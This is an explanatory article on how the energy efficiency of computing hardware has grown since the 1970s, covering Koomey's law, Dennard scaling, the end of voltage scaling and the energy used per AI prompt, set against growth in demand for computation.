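# Energy efficiency of computing hardware since the 1970s and the growth of demand for computation

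## What it means for efficiency to outpace demand

The energy efficiency of computing hardware is the amount of computation a machine completes per unit of electricity. It has risen by many orders of magnitude since the early 1970s, when the first microprocessors put a whole processor on a single chip. For decades it doubled about every year and a half, a trend known as Koomey's law, then rose more slowly. These gains made battery-powered phones and complete computers the size of a bank card possible. Over the same period, people gave computers far more work to do, first on desktop machines, then in data centers (buildings that house large numbers of servers) and most recently in artificial intelligence.

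Greater efficiency reduces the electricity needed for a given amount of computation, but total electricity use falls only if computation grows more slowly than efficiency. In data centers, the two grew at nearly the same rate during the 2010s. In AI, computation has since grown faster than efficiency.

### Units of energy and power

The joule is the standard unit of energy. The watt is a unit of power, the rate at which energy flows, and equals one joule per second. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, which is the energy a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. A watt-hour is a thousandth of that, or 3,600 joules. A television that draws 100 watts uses 900 joules, a quarter of a watt-hour, in nine seconds.

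Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) therefore treats a chip's power consumption and heat output as the same quantity. Designers have to care about efficiency even where electricity is cheap, because cooling limits how much power a chip can use. A phone in use has to stay under a few watts, or it becomes uncomfortably hot to hold.

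Engineers quote efficiency in computations per kilowatt-hour, computations per joule, or computations per second per watt, which differ only by constant factors. A watt is a joule per second, so computations per second per watt are the same as computations per joule. Supercomputer figures usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. The most efficient supercomputer of 2023 reached 65.39 billion FLOP per second per watt, according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025). That equals about 235 million billion FLOP per kilowatt-hour.

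### What counts as a computation

The most basic unit is the instruction, one elementary step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Instruction counts are hard to compare between machines because, as the National Research Council points out, the same program needs a different number of instructions on different computers. Processors have different instruction sets, and the software that translates programs into instructions varies. A processor with very simple instructions may complete more of them per joule than another processor and still use more energy to finish the same job. Theoretical maximums also overstate actual performance. IBM's Power 7 could in principle complete six instructions per clock cycle and Intel's Pentium four, but on many programs such processors averaged slightly more than one.

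Benchmarks partly solve this problem by scoring a machine on how fast it finishes a fixed set of programs. The industry body SPEC publishes well-known benchmark suites, including one from 2000 with 12 programs that work on whole numbers and 14 that work on fractional ones. The National Research Council considers such scores much better than "peak rate", which it describes as a computer's speed "when it is doing nothing". However, manufacturers tune their machines for the benchmarks, and a score helps a buyer only if the programs resemble the buyer's own work.

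Scientific computing and AI consist largely of arithmetic on fractional numbers, so specialists in both fields count floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes less energy than multiplying two 64-bit numbers, so a comparison of FLOP per joule is fair only at the same precision.

The choice of performance score seems to matter little for the long-run trend. AI Impacts, in *Electrical efficiency of computing*, a short summary of Koomey's law, repeats the usual doubling times but says it does not know how the "computations" were measured. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, took their performance figures from the economist William Nordhaus, who had combined several benchmarks to reflect the growing complexity of computing tasks. For machines that Nordhaus had not covered, they scaled from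 other published scores. A different choice of score would have lowered those estimates by up to 8 percent or raised them by up to 20 percent. An error of that size is negligible in a trend that spans many orders of magnitude, though it could easily reverse the ranking of two processors from the same year.

### Three measures of efficiency

**Peak-output efficiency** is the number of computations per joule when a machine runs at full load. Koomey and colleagues divided the computations a machine could perform in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour, and included only machines whose power use had been measured. The measure is well defined and available for very old computers. It is close to how supercomputers actually run, since they are busy most of the time.

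Most computers rarely run at full load. **Typical-use efficiency** is the number of computations per joule over a normal period of use, including idle and sleep time. Jonathan Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD, writing in Electronic Design in 2016, estimated from a battery-life benchmark that computers typically run at their peak only 1 to 2 percent of the time. Suppose a computer draws 100 watts at full load for 2 percent of the time and 50 watts while idle for the rest, an average of 51 watts. If engineers double its peak-output efficiency, so that the same work takes 50 watts, the average falls only to 50 watts. If they instead cut idle power to 5 watts, the average falls to 6.9 watts, and typical-use efficiency rises more than sevenfold with no change at full load.

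Typical-use efficiency is hard to measure because nobody has established a standard record of what computers do over a year. Koomey and Naffziger's usual workaround is to divide an index of a machine's maximum output by an index of its average power use. This gives a trend but no absolute number to compare with peak-output efficiency. For servers between 2009 and 2016, they found that peak-output efficiency doubled every 2.9 years and typical-use efficiency every 1.7 years. Over those seven years, peak-output efficiency rose about fivefold and typical-use efficiency about seventeenfold. The typical-use figure divides each server's peak performance by its power draw at 10 percent load, so it describes companies that leave their servers mostly idle. Google, Microsoft and Amazon load their servers much more heavily, and Koomey and Naffziger expected efficiency there to improve at something like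 the slower, peak-output rate.

**Energy per task** is the electricity it takes to deliver one result to a user, such as an answer from a chatbot. It depends on software as much as on hardware. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, a little less than a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06. Idle machines kept in reserve used 0.02, and cooling and other overhead used another 0.02. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centers, gave 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt.

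The full figure was 33 times lower than a year earlier. Google attributes a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. No generation of chips has brought a 33-fold gain in a year, so a fall in energy per task is weak evidence about hardware. It is also weak evidence about Google's total electricity use, since the study counted neither the training of models nor the growth in prompts. The median is the average energy of whichever model serves the middle prompt, so moving ordinary questions to a smaller model lowers it at once.

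Differences between models can be just as large. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured the energy use of 86 freely downloadable language models. Among those that scored above 80 percent on a mathematics competition, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours. Hardware explains only a small part of this 33-fold range, because the same models used between half and 2.2 times as much energy on other machines. Switching on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, raised energy use about 3.7-fold on the same hardware.

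Many studies of AI instead report energy per token, a token being a word or piece of a word that the model produces. This measures neither a single computation nor a completed task. Each request uses some fixed amount of energy regardless of the answer's length, as *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains, so a longer answer can lower the energy per token while raising the energy per request. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of one model on a database query, one storing most of its internal numbers in 8 bits and the other in 4. The 4-bit version used 14 percent less energy per token but needed 59 percent more tokens to finish. Energy used outside the model's own calls added proportionally less in the 4-bit version, which contributes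 a factor of 0.94. Overall, the 4-bit version used 29 percent more energy to complete the task (0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 = 1.29), though it saved energy on other tasks.

Where the word "efficiency" stands alone, it means computations per joule.

### The energy identity and the break-even rule

One equation governs the whole subject:

energy used = computations performed ÷ computations per joule

Bashir, Irwin and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Computing*, write the equation with computation measured in processor cycles. It is true by definition, so it holds for a single chip or for all the computers in the world. Both terms on the right must refer to the same kind of computation and the same conditions of use. For instance, a full-load efficiency figure underestimates the energy used by machines that are idle most of the day.

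"Energy used" means the electricity that computers draw in operation and, for a whole data center, the energy used for cooling and other overhead. It excludes the energy needed to make chips and construct buildings, which is sometimes large, unless the text mentions manufacturing. Carbon emissions are treated separately because they depend on how the electricity was generated.

The break-even rule follows in two steps. Let computation grow by a fraction *c* in a year and efficiency by a fraction *e*. Next year's energy use is then this year's multiplied by (1 + *c*) / (1 + *e*). Subtracting 1 gives the growth rate of energy:

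growth in energy = (*c* − *e*) / (1 + *e*)

Total energy use rises when the growth rate of computation, *c*, is larger than the growth rate of efficiency, *e*, stays constant when the two are equal and falls when *e* is larger.

If, hypothetically, computation grows 60 percent a year and efficiency grows 40 percent, energy use grows about 14 percent a year (1.60 / 1.40 = 1.14), not the 20 percent that subtracting the rates would suggest. After ten years, computation has grown 110-fold and efficiency 29-fold, so energy use is 3.8 times what it was. Electricity use can therefore rise substantially even while efficiency improves quickly. If the two rates were swapped, energy use would fall by 12.5 percent a year.

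Koomey and colleagues found that the performance of personal computers doubled every 1.45 years from 1981 to 2009, and their computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.49 years. Because these rates were nearly equal, the full-load power of each machine stayed about constant. If nothing else had changed, the electricity used by PCs should have grown in proportion to their number, which rose more than fiftyfold between 1985 and 2008. However, laptops and power-saving modes somewhat reduced the energy that each machine used.

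### From doubling times to growth rates

Researchers usually state these trends as doubling times. If a quantity doubles every *T* years, its annual growth rate is 2^(1/*T*) − 1, and it grows by a factor of 2^(10/*T*) in ten years.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 59% | about 100-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold |
| 2.6 years | 31% | about 14-fold |

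The top row is close to the historical trend. The bottom row is the rate for peak-output efficiency after 2000 that Koomey found when he revisited his earlier data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*. Lengthening the doubling time from 1.5 to 2.6 years reduces the efficiency gain over a decade by a factor of seven.

Energy use falls only if efficiency doubles in less time than computation does. Small differences in doubling time compound, so rounding matters. Writers give the doubling time in Koomey's law as 1.5, 1.57 or 1.6 years, which over ten years means efficiency gains of 102-fold, 83-fold and 76-fold respectively.

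### Did efficiency grow faster, and did it create demand?

Determining whether efficiency or computation grew faster requires comparing their growth rates over the same years and for the same machines. That comparison cannot establish whether efficiency caused some of the extra computation.

Greater efficiency makes each computation cheaper to run, so people tend to run more of them. Economists call the part of the expected saving lost to this extra use the rebound effect. Its size depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which is why Bashir and colleagues regard the effect of efficiency on energy use as largely an economic question rather than a technical one.

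Measured growth rates alone are not enough to determine whether efficiency gains reduced energy use. In the invented case, computation grew 60 percent a year, efficiency 40 percent and energy use 14 percent. Suppose computation would have grown 60 percent a year even without the efficiency gains, because people wanted the results at almost any price. Energy use would then also have grown 60 percent a year, so the gains saved a great deal of electricity. Now suppose that without the gains, the cost of power would have held growth in computation to 10 percent a year. Energy use would then have grown 10 percent a year rather than 14 percent, so the gains raised it. Because the measured figures are the same in both cases, telling them apart requires an estimate of how much computing people would have done without the gains.

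## 1971 to 2004: shrinking transistors and Koomey's law

Intel introduced the first single-chip microprocessor, the 4004, in November 1971. *CPU DB*, an article by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues about a database of 790 processors, reports that the 4004 had 2,300 transistors, completed 60,000 instructions per second and used half a watt. It therefore completed 120,000 instructions per joule, while a Pentium 4 of 2004 completed about 17 million, roughly 140 times as many. Each Pentium 4 instruction could also do more, since the chip handled numbers 32 bits at a time, compared with four for the 4004.

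Between those two chips, manufacturers made transistors much smaller and lowered the voltage that drives them. Both changes reduce the energy each operation uses and tend to make chips faster.

### How a transistor uses energy

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. When it turns on, charge flows onto or off a small piece of wiring, whose voltage represents a 1 or a 0. The wiring and the transistors connected to it act as a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Its capacitance, *C*, is the amount of charge it holds per volt.

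Two Intel researchers, Grochowski and Annavaram, in *Energy per Instruction Trends in Intel® Microprocessors*, follow the energy through one cycle of switching. Charging the capacitor to a voltage *V* stores ½*CV*² in it and turns the same amount into heat in the transistor that lets the current in. Draining the capacitor turns the stored ½*CV*² into heat in a second transistor. One full cycle therefore costs

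energy per switching cycle = *CV*²

Halving the capacitance halves the energy used per switching cycle, while halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter. A cycle at 5 volts uses 25 times as much energy as a cycle at 1 volt.

Multiplying by the number of cycles per second gives the power of a whole chip:

power = *a* × *CV*² × *f*

Here *C* is the total capacitance of the chip's circuits, *f* is the clock frequency and *a* is the fraction of the circuits that switch in an average clock cycle. A higher clock frequency raises power but leaves the energy per operation unchanged, because the chip also finishes its work sooner. Efficiency depends on the voltage and on how much capacitance has to switch for each instruction. Grochowski and Annavaram point out that each new manufacturing process reduces the capacitance of a given circuit, but each new processor design tends to use more circuitry per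 instruction.

The formula covers only the energy used in switching. It omits leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off, which was small for most of this period. It also omits the steady current that chips of the 1970s drew even when nothing was switching.

### Dennard's scaling rules

In 1970, IBM wanted a memory chip that would cost about a thousandth as much per bit as the main memory of the day. Critchlow (1999), who worked on the problem at IBM, recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* that the chip needed transistors with features about one micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter) long, a fifth of the usual size. He and Robert Dennard decided to shrink a transistor they already understood instead of designing a new one. They wanted to keep the electric field inside it constant, so that the smaller version would be just as reliable. Within a few days, Dennard and Fritz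 Gaensslen had derived the rules for shrinking it this way.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, set out these rules for the MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern digital chips. The designer divides every dimension by a factor *k*, including the thickness of the insulating layers, and divides every voltage by *k* as well. The silicon also needs *k* times the concentration of added impurities. The consequences follow step by step:

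1. Each circuit's area falls by *k*², because its length and width both fall by *k*.
2. The electric field stays the same, because the voltage and the distance across which it acts fall together. Electrons therefore move at the same speed as before, and the current falls by *k*.
3. Capacitance falls by *k*. The capacitor's area is *k*² times smaller, which reduces capacitance, but its insulator is *k* times thinner, which increases it.
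4. The energy per switch, *CV*², falls by *k*³: one factor of *k* from the capacitance and two from the voltage.
5. The circuit switches *k* times as fast. The time it takes is the charge to be moved, *CV*, divided by the current, and *CV* falls by *k*² while the current falls by *k*.
6. Power per circuit falls by *k*², since each switch costs *k*³ times less but happens *k* times as often.
7. Power per unit of area stays constant, because power and area per circuit both fall by *k*².

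With *k* = 5, as in the IBM project, a chip of the same size holds 25 times as many circuits, runs five times as fast and produces no more heat, so it performs 125 times as many switches per joule.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors of both sizes. After they rescaled the voltages and currents fivefold, the small transistor's measured curves were quite similar to those of the large one. The small transistor needed an insulating layer only 20 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) thick. When Dennard mentioned this figure at a conference in 1972, he heard a lot of laughter. Many engineers at the time thought 100 nanometers was near the practical limit.

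The 1974 paper also identified two problems. The first was that a transistor turns off gradually as its voltage falls, and shrinking it does not make the cutoff sharper. Lower operating voltages therefore leave less room between "on" and "off", which makes leakage harder to control. The second was that a wire that shrinks in every dimension has *k* times the resistance, so signals take as long as before to cross it, even though the transistors have become faster.

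Chipmakers usually shrank their transistors in steps of about 1.4, which halves the area of each one. In such a step, ideal scaling cuts the energy per switch by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. If a new generation arrives every two years, the number of switches per joule doubles every 1.4 years:

2 years × ln 2 / ln 2.7 ≈ 1.4 years

This is close to the historical trend in computations per joule, but Dennard's rules don't fully explain that trend. New generations came more slowly than that for much of the period. Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, puts the interval at about three years in the 1970s and 1980s. At that pace, even ideal scaling doubles the number of switches per joule only every 2.1 years. The industry also departed from Dennard's rule for voltage.

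### Moore's law and efficiency

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not their energy use. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had been doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. The number of transistors on microprocessors doubled about every 1.8 years between 1971 and 2006, according to Koomey and colleagues. They also note that Moore never said computing performance doubles every 18 months, which is the best-known version of his law.

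Dennard scaling connects Moore's law to efficiency. When transistors shrink by a factor of 1.4, a chip of the same area holds twice as many. Under Dennard's rules each one also switches 1.4 times as fast, so the chip performs about 2.7 times as many switches per second on the same total power. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues write in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the lower energy per switch exactly offsets the extra power needed for more gates that switch faster.

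Without that offset, doubling the number of transistors would have made each generation of chips hotter. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Dennard scaling was therefore necessary for Moore's law to last for decades, though not sufficient. Manufacturers also had to find ways to make smaller features cheaply and with few defects.

Moore's law can also hold without any gain in efficiency, because a manufacturer can fit more transistors of the same kind on a bigger chip, which adds computing capacity but also increases power use. Danowitz and colleagues found that in the 25 years after Intel released its 386 processor, the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold, while the number of transistors per processor grew 16,000-fold. Part of the difference came from larger chips. The 386 measured 103 square millimeters, and later Intel processors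 measured up to 296.

### Five volts, CMOS and the slow fall in voltage

Most early MOSFET chips ran on 10 to 20 volts. In the early 1970s their makers moved to 5 volts, the standard for a popular older family of logic chips, so that customers could use the two together. They then stayed at 5 volts for at least 15 years while they shrank the transistors, as Critchlow recounts.

When transistors shrink at a constant voltage, the energy per switch falls only by *k*, through the lower capacitance, instead of by *k*³ as under Dennard's rules. In theory, circuits become *k*² times as fast because the stronger electric field drives more current. Each circuit then uses *k* times as much power in an area *k*² times smaller, so power per unit of area rises by *k*³, or 2.7-fold per generation with *k* = 1.4. Real circuits sped up by less than *k*² because electrons in a strong field approach a maximum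 velocity.

Manufacturers had practical reasons to accept this. They and their customers had invested heavily in 5-volt parts, which were awkward to connect to chips that ran at a different voltage. In the 1970s and early 1980s, heat was not yet a serious limit for most chips. When engineers began to press for 3.3 volts in the mid-1980s, systems designers and marketers resisted.

A change in circuit design kept the 5-volt standard in use for several more years. The chips of the mid-1970s mostly used NMOS, which has only one type of transistor. An NMOS gate draws current whenever its output is in one of its two states, even when nothing is switching. CMOS pairs two opposite types of transistor so that one is off when the other is on, and current flows almost only during switching. Critchlow credits CMOS with essentially eliminating this steady power use. CMOS became more valuable as chips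 took on more functions, because a smaller share of the circuits was active at any moment and the idle ones used very little power. Dennard's rules do not include this gain, and the industry could make it only once.

Voltage began to fall in the first half of the 1990s, with chips whose smallest features measured 0.6 micrometers. The standard became 3.3 volts, then 2.5 and then 1.8. Danowitz and colleagues found that voltage fell only with about the square root of feature size until features reached 0.13 micrometers. A common explanation, which they cite, is that a higher voltage made gates faster and less sensitive to electrical noise, though it also produced more heat. Over the longer run, González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, puts the decline in the minimum supply voltage at 8 percent a year. Dennard's rule would have required a decline of about 11 percent a year with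 a new generation every three years, or 16 percent with one every two.

The difference in voltage greatly affects efficiency. The table shows the result of shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 under each policy.

| Voltage in each generation | Fall in energy per switch | Doubling time of switches per joule, 2-year generations | Doubling time, 3-year generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 1.4-fold (Dennard's rule) | 2.7-fold | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
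| Falls 1.2-fold (square root of feature size) | 2.0-fold | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Stays constant | 1.4-fold | 4.1 years | 6.2 years |

Danowitz and colleagues report that from the 386 of 1985 to the Pentium 4, feature size fell 16-fold and voltage fell about fourfold. The energy per switch therefore fell about 256-fold (16 × 4²). Under ideal scaling, voltage would also have fallen 16-fold, and the energy per switch would have fallen 4,096-fold (16³). A 256-fold fall over roughly two decades is equivalent to efficiency doubling every two and a half years. Smaller transistors and lower voltages thus account for much of the improvement in efficiency, but not for a doubling every year and a half.

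### From the 4004 to the Pentium 4

The next table follows Intel's processors through these changes. The clock speed and power of the 4004 come from Danowitz and colleagues, and its voltage is the range that Critchlow gives for early MOSFET chips in general. The other clock speeds, voltages and power figures come from Grochowski and Annavaram. The last column is power divided by clock frequency, in nanojoules (billionths of a joule).

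| Processor (feature size) | Clock | Voltage | Power | Energy per clock cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 (1971) | 0.74 MHz | 10–20 V | 0.5 W | 676 nJ |
| 486 (0.8 µm) | 66 MHz | 5 V | 4.9 W | 74 nJ |
| Pentium (0.8 µm) | 66 MHz | 5 V | 13 W | 197 nJ |
| Pentium (0.6 µm) | 100 MHz | 3.3 V | 10.1 W | 101 nJ |
| Pentium Pro (0.6 µm) | 150 MHz | 3.1 V | 29.2 W | 195 nJ |
| Pentium III (0.18 µm) | 1,000 MHz | 1.75 V | 29.0 W | 29 nJ |
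| Pentium 4 (0.18 µm) | 2,000 MHz | 1.75 V | 75.3 W | 38 nJ |
| Pentium 4 (0.13 µm) | 3,400 MHz | 1.525 V | 89 W | 26 nJ |
| Pentium 4 (0.09 µm) | 3,600 MHz | 1.47 V | 103 W | 29 nJ |

Energy per cycle fell whenever Intel moved an existing design to smaller transistors and a lower voltage, as with the two Pentiums. It rose when Intel introduced a more complex design on the same process. At 0.8 micrometers and 5 volts, the first Pentium was twice as fast as the 486 on a standard benchmark but used 2.7 times as much power.

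Clock cycles are a poor measure of computation because processors differ in how much work they complete per cycle. For the last version of the Pentium 4, which had 0.065-micrometer features, Grochowski and Annavaram estimate half an instruction per cycle and 48 nanojoules per instruction, or 21 million instructions per joule. Adjusting this figure by benchmark scores and power gives approximate values for the other recent chips in the table: 14 million for the Pentium III, and 9, 15 and 17 million for the three versions of the Pentium 4. The first Pentium 4 was therefore about a third less efficient than the Pentium III on the same manufacturing process, but 70 percent faster.

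Chips became hotter even as they became more efficient, because their speed grew faster than their efficiency. A chip's power is its instructions per second divided by its instructions per joule. Between the 4004 and the 0.09-micrometer Pentium 4, instructions per joule rose about 140-fold, but instructions per second rose almost 30,000-fold. Power therefore rose about 200-fold, from half a watt to 103 watts. González finds that the power of microprocessors in general rose by about two orders of magnitude during the 1980s and 1990s.

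Much of this was a choice, because buyers paid for speed and designers used the energy savings from each new process to provide it. Besides using faster transistors, designers divided each instruction into more and shorter steps, which allowed a higher clock frequency. The 386 had two steps, and the last Pentium 4 designs had more than 30. According to Danowitz and colleagues, clock speeds would have reached only about 500 MHz by around 2010 if they had risen only as fast as transistor speeds. Power per unit of chip area rose more than 32-fold from the 386 to the chips of 2005, though Dennard's rules would have kept it constant.

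Danowitz and colleagues calculate that the changes in feature size, voltage and frequency should have raised power per area 200-fold, more than it actually rose. They attribute the difference to better circuits and processor designs, including clock gating, which stops the clock signal to idle parts of the chip. They estimate that such techniques eventually cut power about eightfold, but the savings had stopped growing.

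Grochowski and Annavaram compare Intel's desktop processors as if all had been made with the same manufacturing process. On that basis, power use rose with performance raised to an exponent of 1.75, so doubling the speed of a single program took about 3.4 times the power. The last Pentium 4 was about eight times as fast as the 486 but used 38 times the power, or about five times as much energy per instruction. Without better transistors, Intel's desktop processors would have become steadily less efficient.

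Intel made a different choice for its laptop chips in the same period. The Pentium M with 0.09-micrometer features used 21 watts, compared with 103 for the Pentium 4 on the same process, and reached 82 percent of the Pentium 4's benchmark score, making it about four times as efficient. Its designers used fewer steps per instruction and more clock gating, and had the chip do more useful work in each cycle.

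### Koomey's study of whole computers

A computer needs memory, disks and a power supply as well as a processor. To find the long-run trend for complete machines, Koomey and colleagues collected data on 76 computers, beginning with ENIAC, the room-sized machine that the US War Department unveiled in 1946. They released a first version of their article in 2009 and the final one in *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing* in 2011. Intel and Microsoft funded the work.

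Measured power use was harder to find than Nordhaus's performance figures. For the oldest computers, the team used surveys the US Army published between 1955 and 1964. The computer designer Gordon Bell supplied figures for several minicomputers of the 1960s. For old personal computers, Koomey found working examples and measured their power use himself. In a 2010 talk, he said they were in Microsoft's computer archives, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a private collector's archive and his in-laws' basement.

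The team plotted the logarithm of computations per kilowatt-hour against the year, so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, and fitted a line whose slope gives the doubling time. For all computers from 1946 to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.6 years, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.983. For personal computers from 1975 to 2009, the doubling time was 1.5 years and R² was 0.970. *MIT Technology Review* reported the result in 2011 as "Koomey's law", in the article *A New and Improved Moore's Law*.

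The trend is older than the microprocessor. Among ten machines from 1946 to 1958, most of which used vacuum tubes, efficiency doubled every 1.35 years. Dennard scaling cannot explain that, since it applies only to MOSFETs. Koomey gave a more general explanation, telling MIT Technology Review that such progress is "a fundamental characteristic of information technology that uses electrons for switching". Smaller components with lower capacitance switch faster and use less energy, whether they are tubes or transistors, so an engineer trying to build a faster computer tends to make it more efficient too.

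The personal computers in the study cover most processor generations from the IBM PC to the Pentium 4. The following figures are for full load, converted from the published values to computations per joule.

| Computer | Year | Processor | Million computations per second | Power | Computations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC | 1981 | 8088 | 0.25 | 72 W | 3,500 |
| Compaq Deskpro 386 | 1986 | 386 | 2.15 | 174 W | 12,000 |
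| Gateway 2000 486/33C | 1991 | 486 | 15 | 65 W | 230,000 |
| Dell OptiPlex GXI | 1999 | Pentium | 183 | 86 W | 2.1 million |
| Gateway ATX | 2000 | Pentium III | 1,350 | 56 W | 24 million |
| Gateway 700XL | 2002 | Pentium 4 | 7,210 | 152 W | 47 million |
| Dell OptiPlex GX270 | 2004 | Pentium 4 | 9,630 | 109 W | 88 million |

Computations per joule rose 66-fold in the ten years between the IBM PC and the Gateway 486, doubling every 1.65 years. Yet chips still ran at 5 volts, and at that voltage switches per joule doubled only about every six years. CMOS and better processor designs explain part of the gap, and the other components probably explain the rest. A 486 used about 5 watts even at 66 MHz, less than a tenth of the 65 watts the whole Gateway computer drew. Power supplies, disk drives and circuit boards used most of the electricity, and their consumption did not rise with processor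 speed, so a computer with a faster processor could do many more computations with nearly the same power.

By 2004 little was left to gain in this way. A 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 used 89 watts, while a whole Dell OptiPlex GX270 computer with a slightly slower version of the chip used 109. When the processor uses most of a computer's power, making it faster makes the whole machine more efficient only if the processor itself becomes more efficient.

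### How reliable the trend is

All these figures describe computers at full load, which even servers in typical businesses reached only 5 to 15 percent of the time, according to Koomey and colleagues. The full-load figures were partly estimates, because most earlier studies had measured idle computers. For some machines, the team used the highest power drawn during startup. For several machines from around 2001, they added 20 watts, the median difference between idle and full load in another data set, to the idle figure. For some of the newer computers, they created a full load by opening 15 browser windows in quick succession. These methods could easily make a single machine's figure wrong by tens of percent, but errors of that size are too small to affect the long-run trend.

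The performance scores contain a larger error. For most machines that Nordhaus had not covered, the team converted a theoretical rating into his units by comparison with a reference computer. They used a Dell workstation from 2000 as the reference for machines from 1999 to 2004, and one from 2006 for later machines. The same theoretical rating converts to 2.2 times as many computations per second with the older reference. As a result, a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 in a 2005 computer has half the score of a 3 GHz Pentium 4 in the 2004 OptiPlex. The scores of Pentium 4 machines from 2002 to 2004 are probably too high, perhaps by a factor of about two. Dividing the 2004 figure by 2.2 lengthens the doubling time from the IBM PC to the OptiPlex from 1.6 to 1.7 years.

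The selection of machines is uneven. Only five computers represent the years from 1963 to 1981: two from the 1960s, a minicomputer, a supercomputer and the IBM PC. There is therefore very little evidence for the first decade of the microprocessor. Of the 45 computers from 1981 onward, 30 date from 2000 or later. Laptops appear only in 2008 and 2009. The two in the sample were roughly twice as efficient as desktops of the same years, so they raise the end of the trend line. Each model also counts equally, regardless of how many units it sold.

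Differences in design could outweigh years of progress. IBM's PS/2 E of 1993, a desktop computer built to save energy, used 13 watts and performed about 1.1 million computations per joule. The 1999 Dell in the table was only twice as efficient, although at the trend rate, efficiency would have risen 14-fold in six years. The Dell fell short partly because its 200 MHz Pentium was already slow by 1999.

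The high R² makes the fit look more precise than it is. Computers in the sample typically lie a factor of 3.4 above or below the line, equivalent to almost three years of progress. R² is still close to 1 because this scatter is small compared with the roughly four-trillion-fold improvement in efficiency between ENIAC and the best laptop of 2008. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is also narrow, at about 1.53 to 1.62 years, but it assumes a constant rate of growth over all 63 years.

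The study's own data suggest that the rate of improvement had slowed. The median computer from 2001 performed about 28 million computations per joule and the median computer from 2009 about 213 million, a 7.5-fold increase in eight years. Doubling every 1.57 years would have produced a 34-fold increase. The doubling time was instead about 2.8 years, close to the 2.6 years that Koomey later found for the period after 2000. By 2009, efficiency had fallen behind the earlier pace by a factor of between four and five. This gap is hardly more than the normal scatter around the trend line, so a single straight line still fitted the data well.

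## After 2004: why the gains slowed and what replaced falling voltage

Efficiency improved more slowly in the 2000s than before, mainly because chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much. The Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at about 1.5 volts. Two decades later, most processors still need roughly 0.7 to 1 volt at full speed, although their transistors are far smaller. The energy per switch rises with the square of the voltage, so the industry lost most of the saving expected under Dennard's scaling rules. It has since found other ways to save energy, but many of them work only once or only for certain kinds of computation.

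### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate, the electrode that controls it, passes a threshold. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. With a supply of 1.2 volts and a threshold of 0.3, the margin is 0.9 volts. Halving only the supply would reduce the margin to 0.3 volts and make the transistor much slower, so designers have to lower the threshold as well.

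A lower threshold increases leakage. Electrons in silicon have a range of thermal energies, and even in a transistor that is off, a few have enough energy to cross the barrier that should stop them. Their number rises exponentially as the barrier gets lower:

leakage ∝ 10^(−threshold / *S*), where *S* = *n* × 2.3 × *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *q*

*k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *q* the charge of an electron. At room temperature, *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*q* is about 26 millivolts, so *S* is about 60 millivolts times *n*. The factor *n* describes how well the gate controls the current, and would be 1 in a perfect transistor of this type but is higher in real ones. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts therefore raises leakage tenfold in a perfect transistor and somewhat less in a real one, but the real one needs a higher threshold to keep leakage equally low.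 Making the transistor smaller does not reduce *S*, and although cooling it would, processors in use are well above room temperature.

Suppose a chip has 100 million perfect transistors (*n* = 1), each of which leaks a billionth of an ampere at a threshold of 350 millivolts. At 1 volt, the chip wastes 0.1 watts. One step of Dennard scaling reduces the threshold by a factor of 1.4, to 250 millivolts, and raises the wasted power about 46-fold, to 4.6 watts. A second step, to 179 millivolts, raises it to roughly 70 watts. Earlier chips had thresholds high enough for manufacturers to accept several tenfold increases in leakage, but by the early 2000s thresholds were too low to allow more.

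Charge also escaped through the gate's insulating layer. In 1972, Dennard's audience had laughed at the idea of a layer 20 nanometers thick. By 2004 the layer was about 1.2 nanometers thick, or a few atoms, and electrons passed through it. Intel largely solved this problem in 2007 with a thicker layer of a hafnium-based material that preserved the gate's control over the current, but this did not remove the 60-millivolt limit.

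### Heat limits and dark silicon

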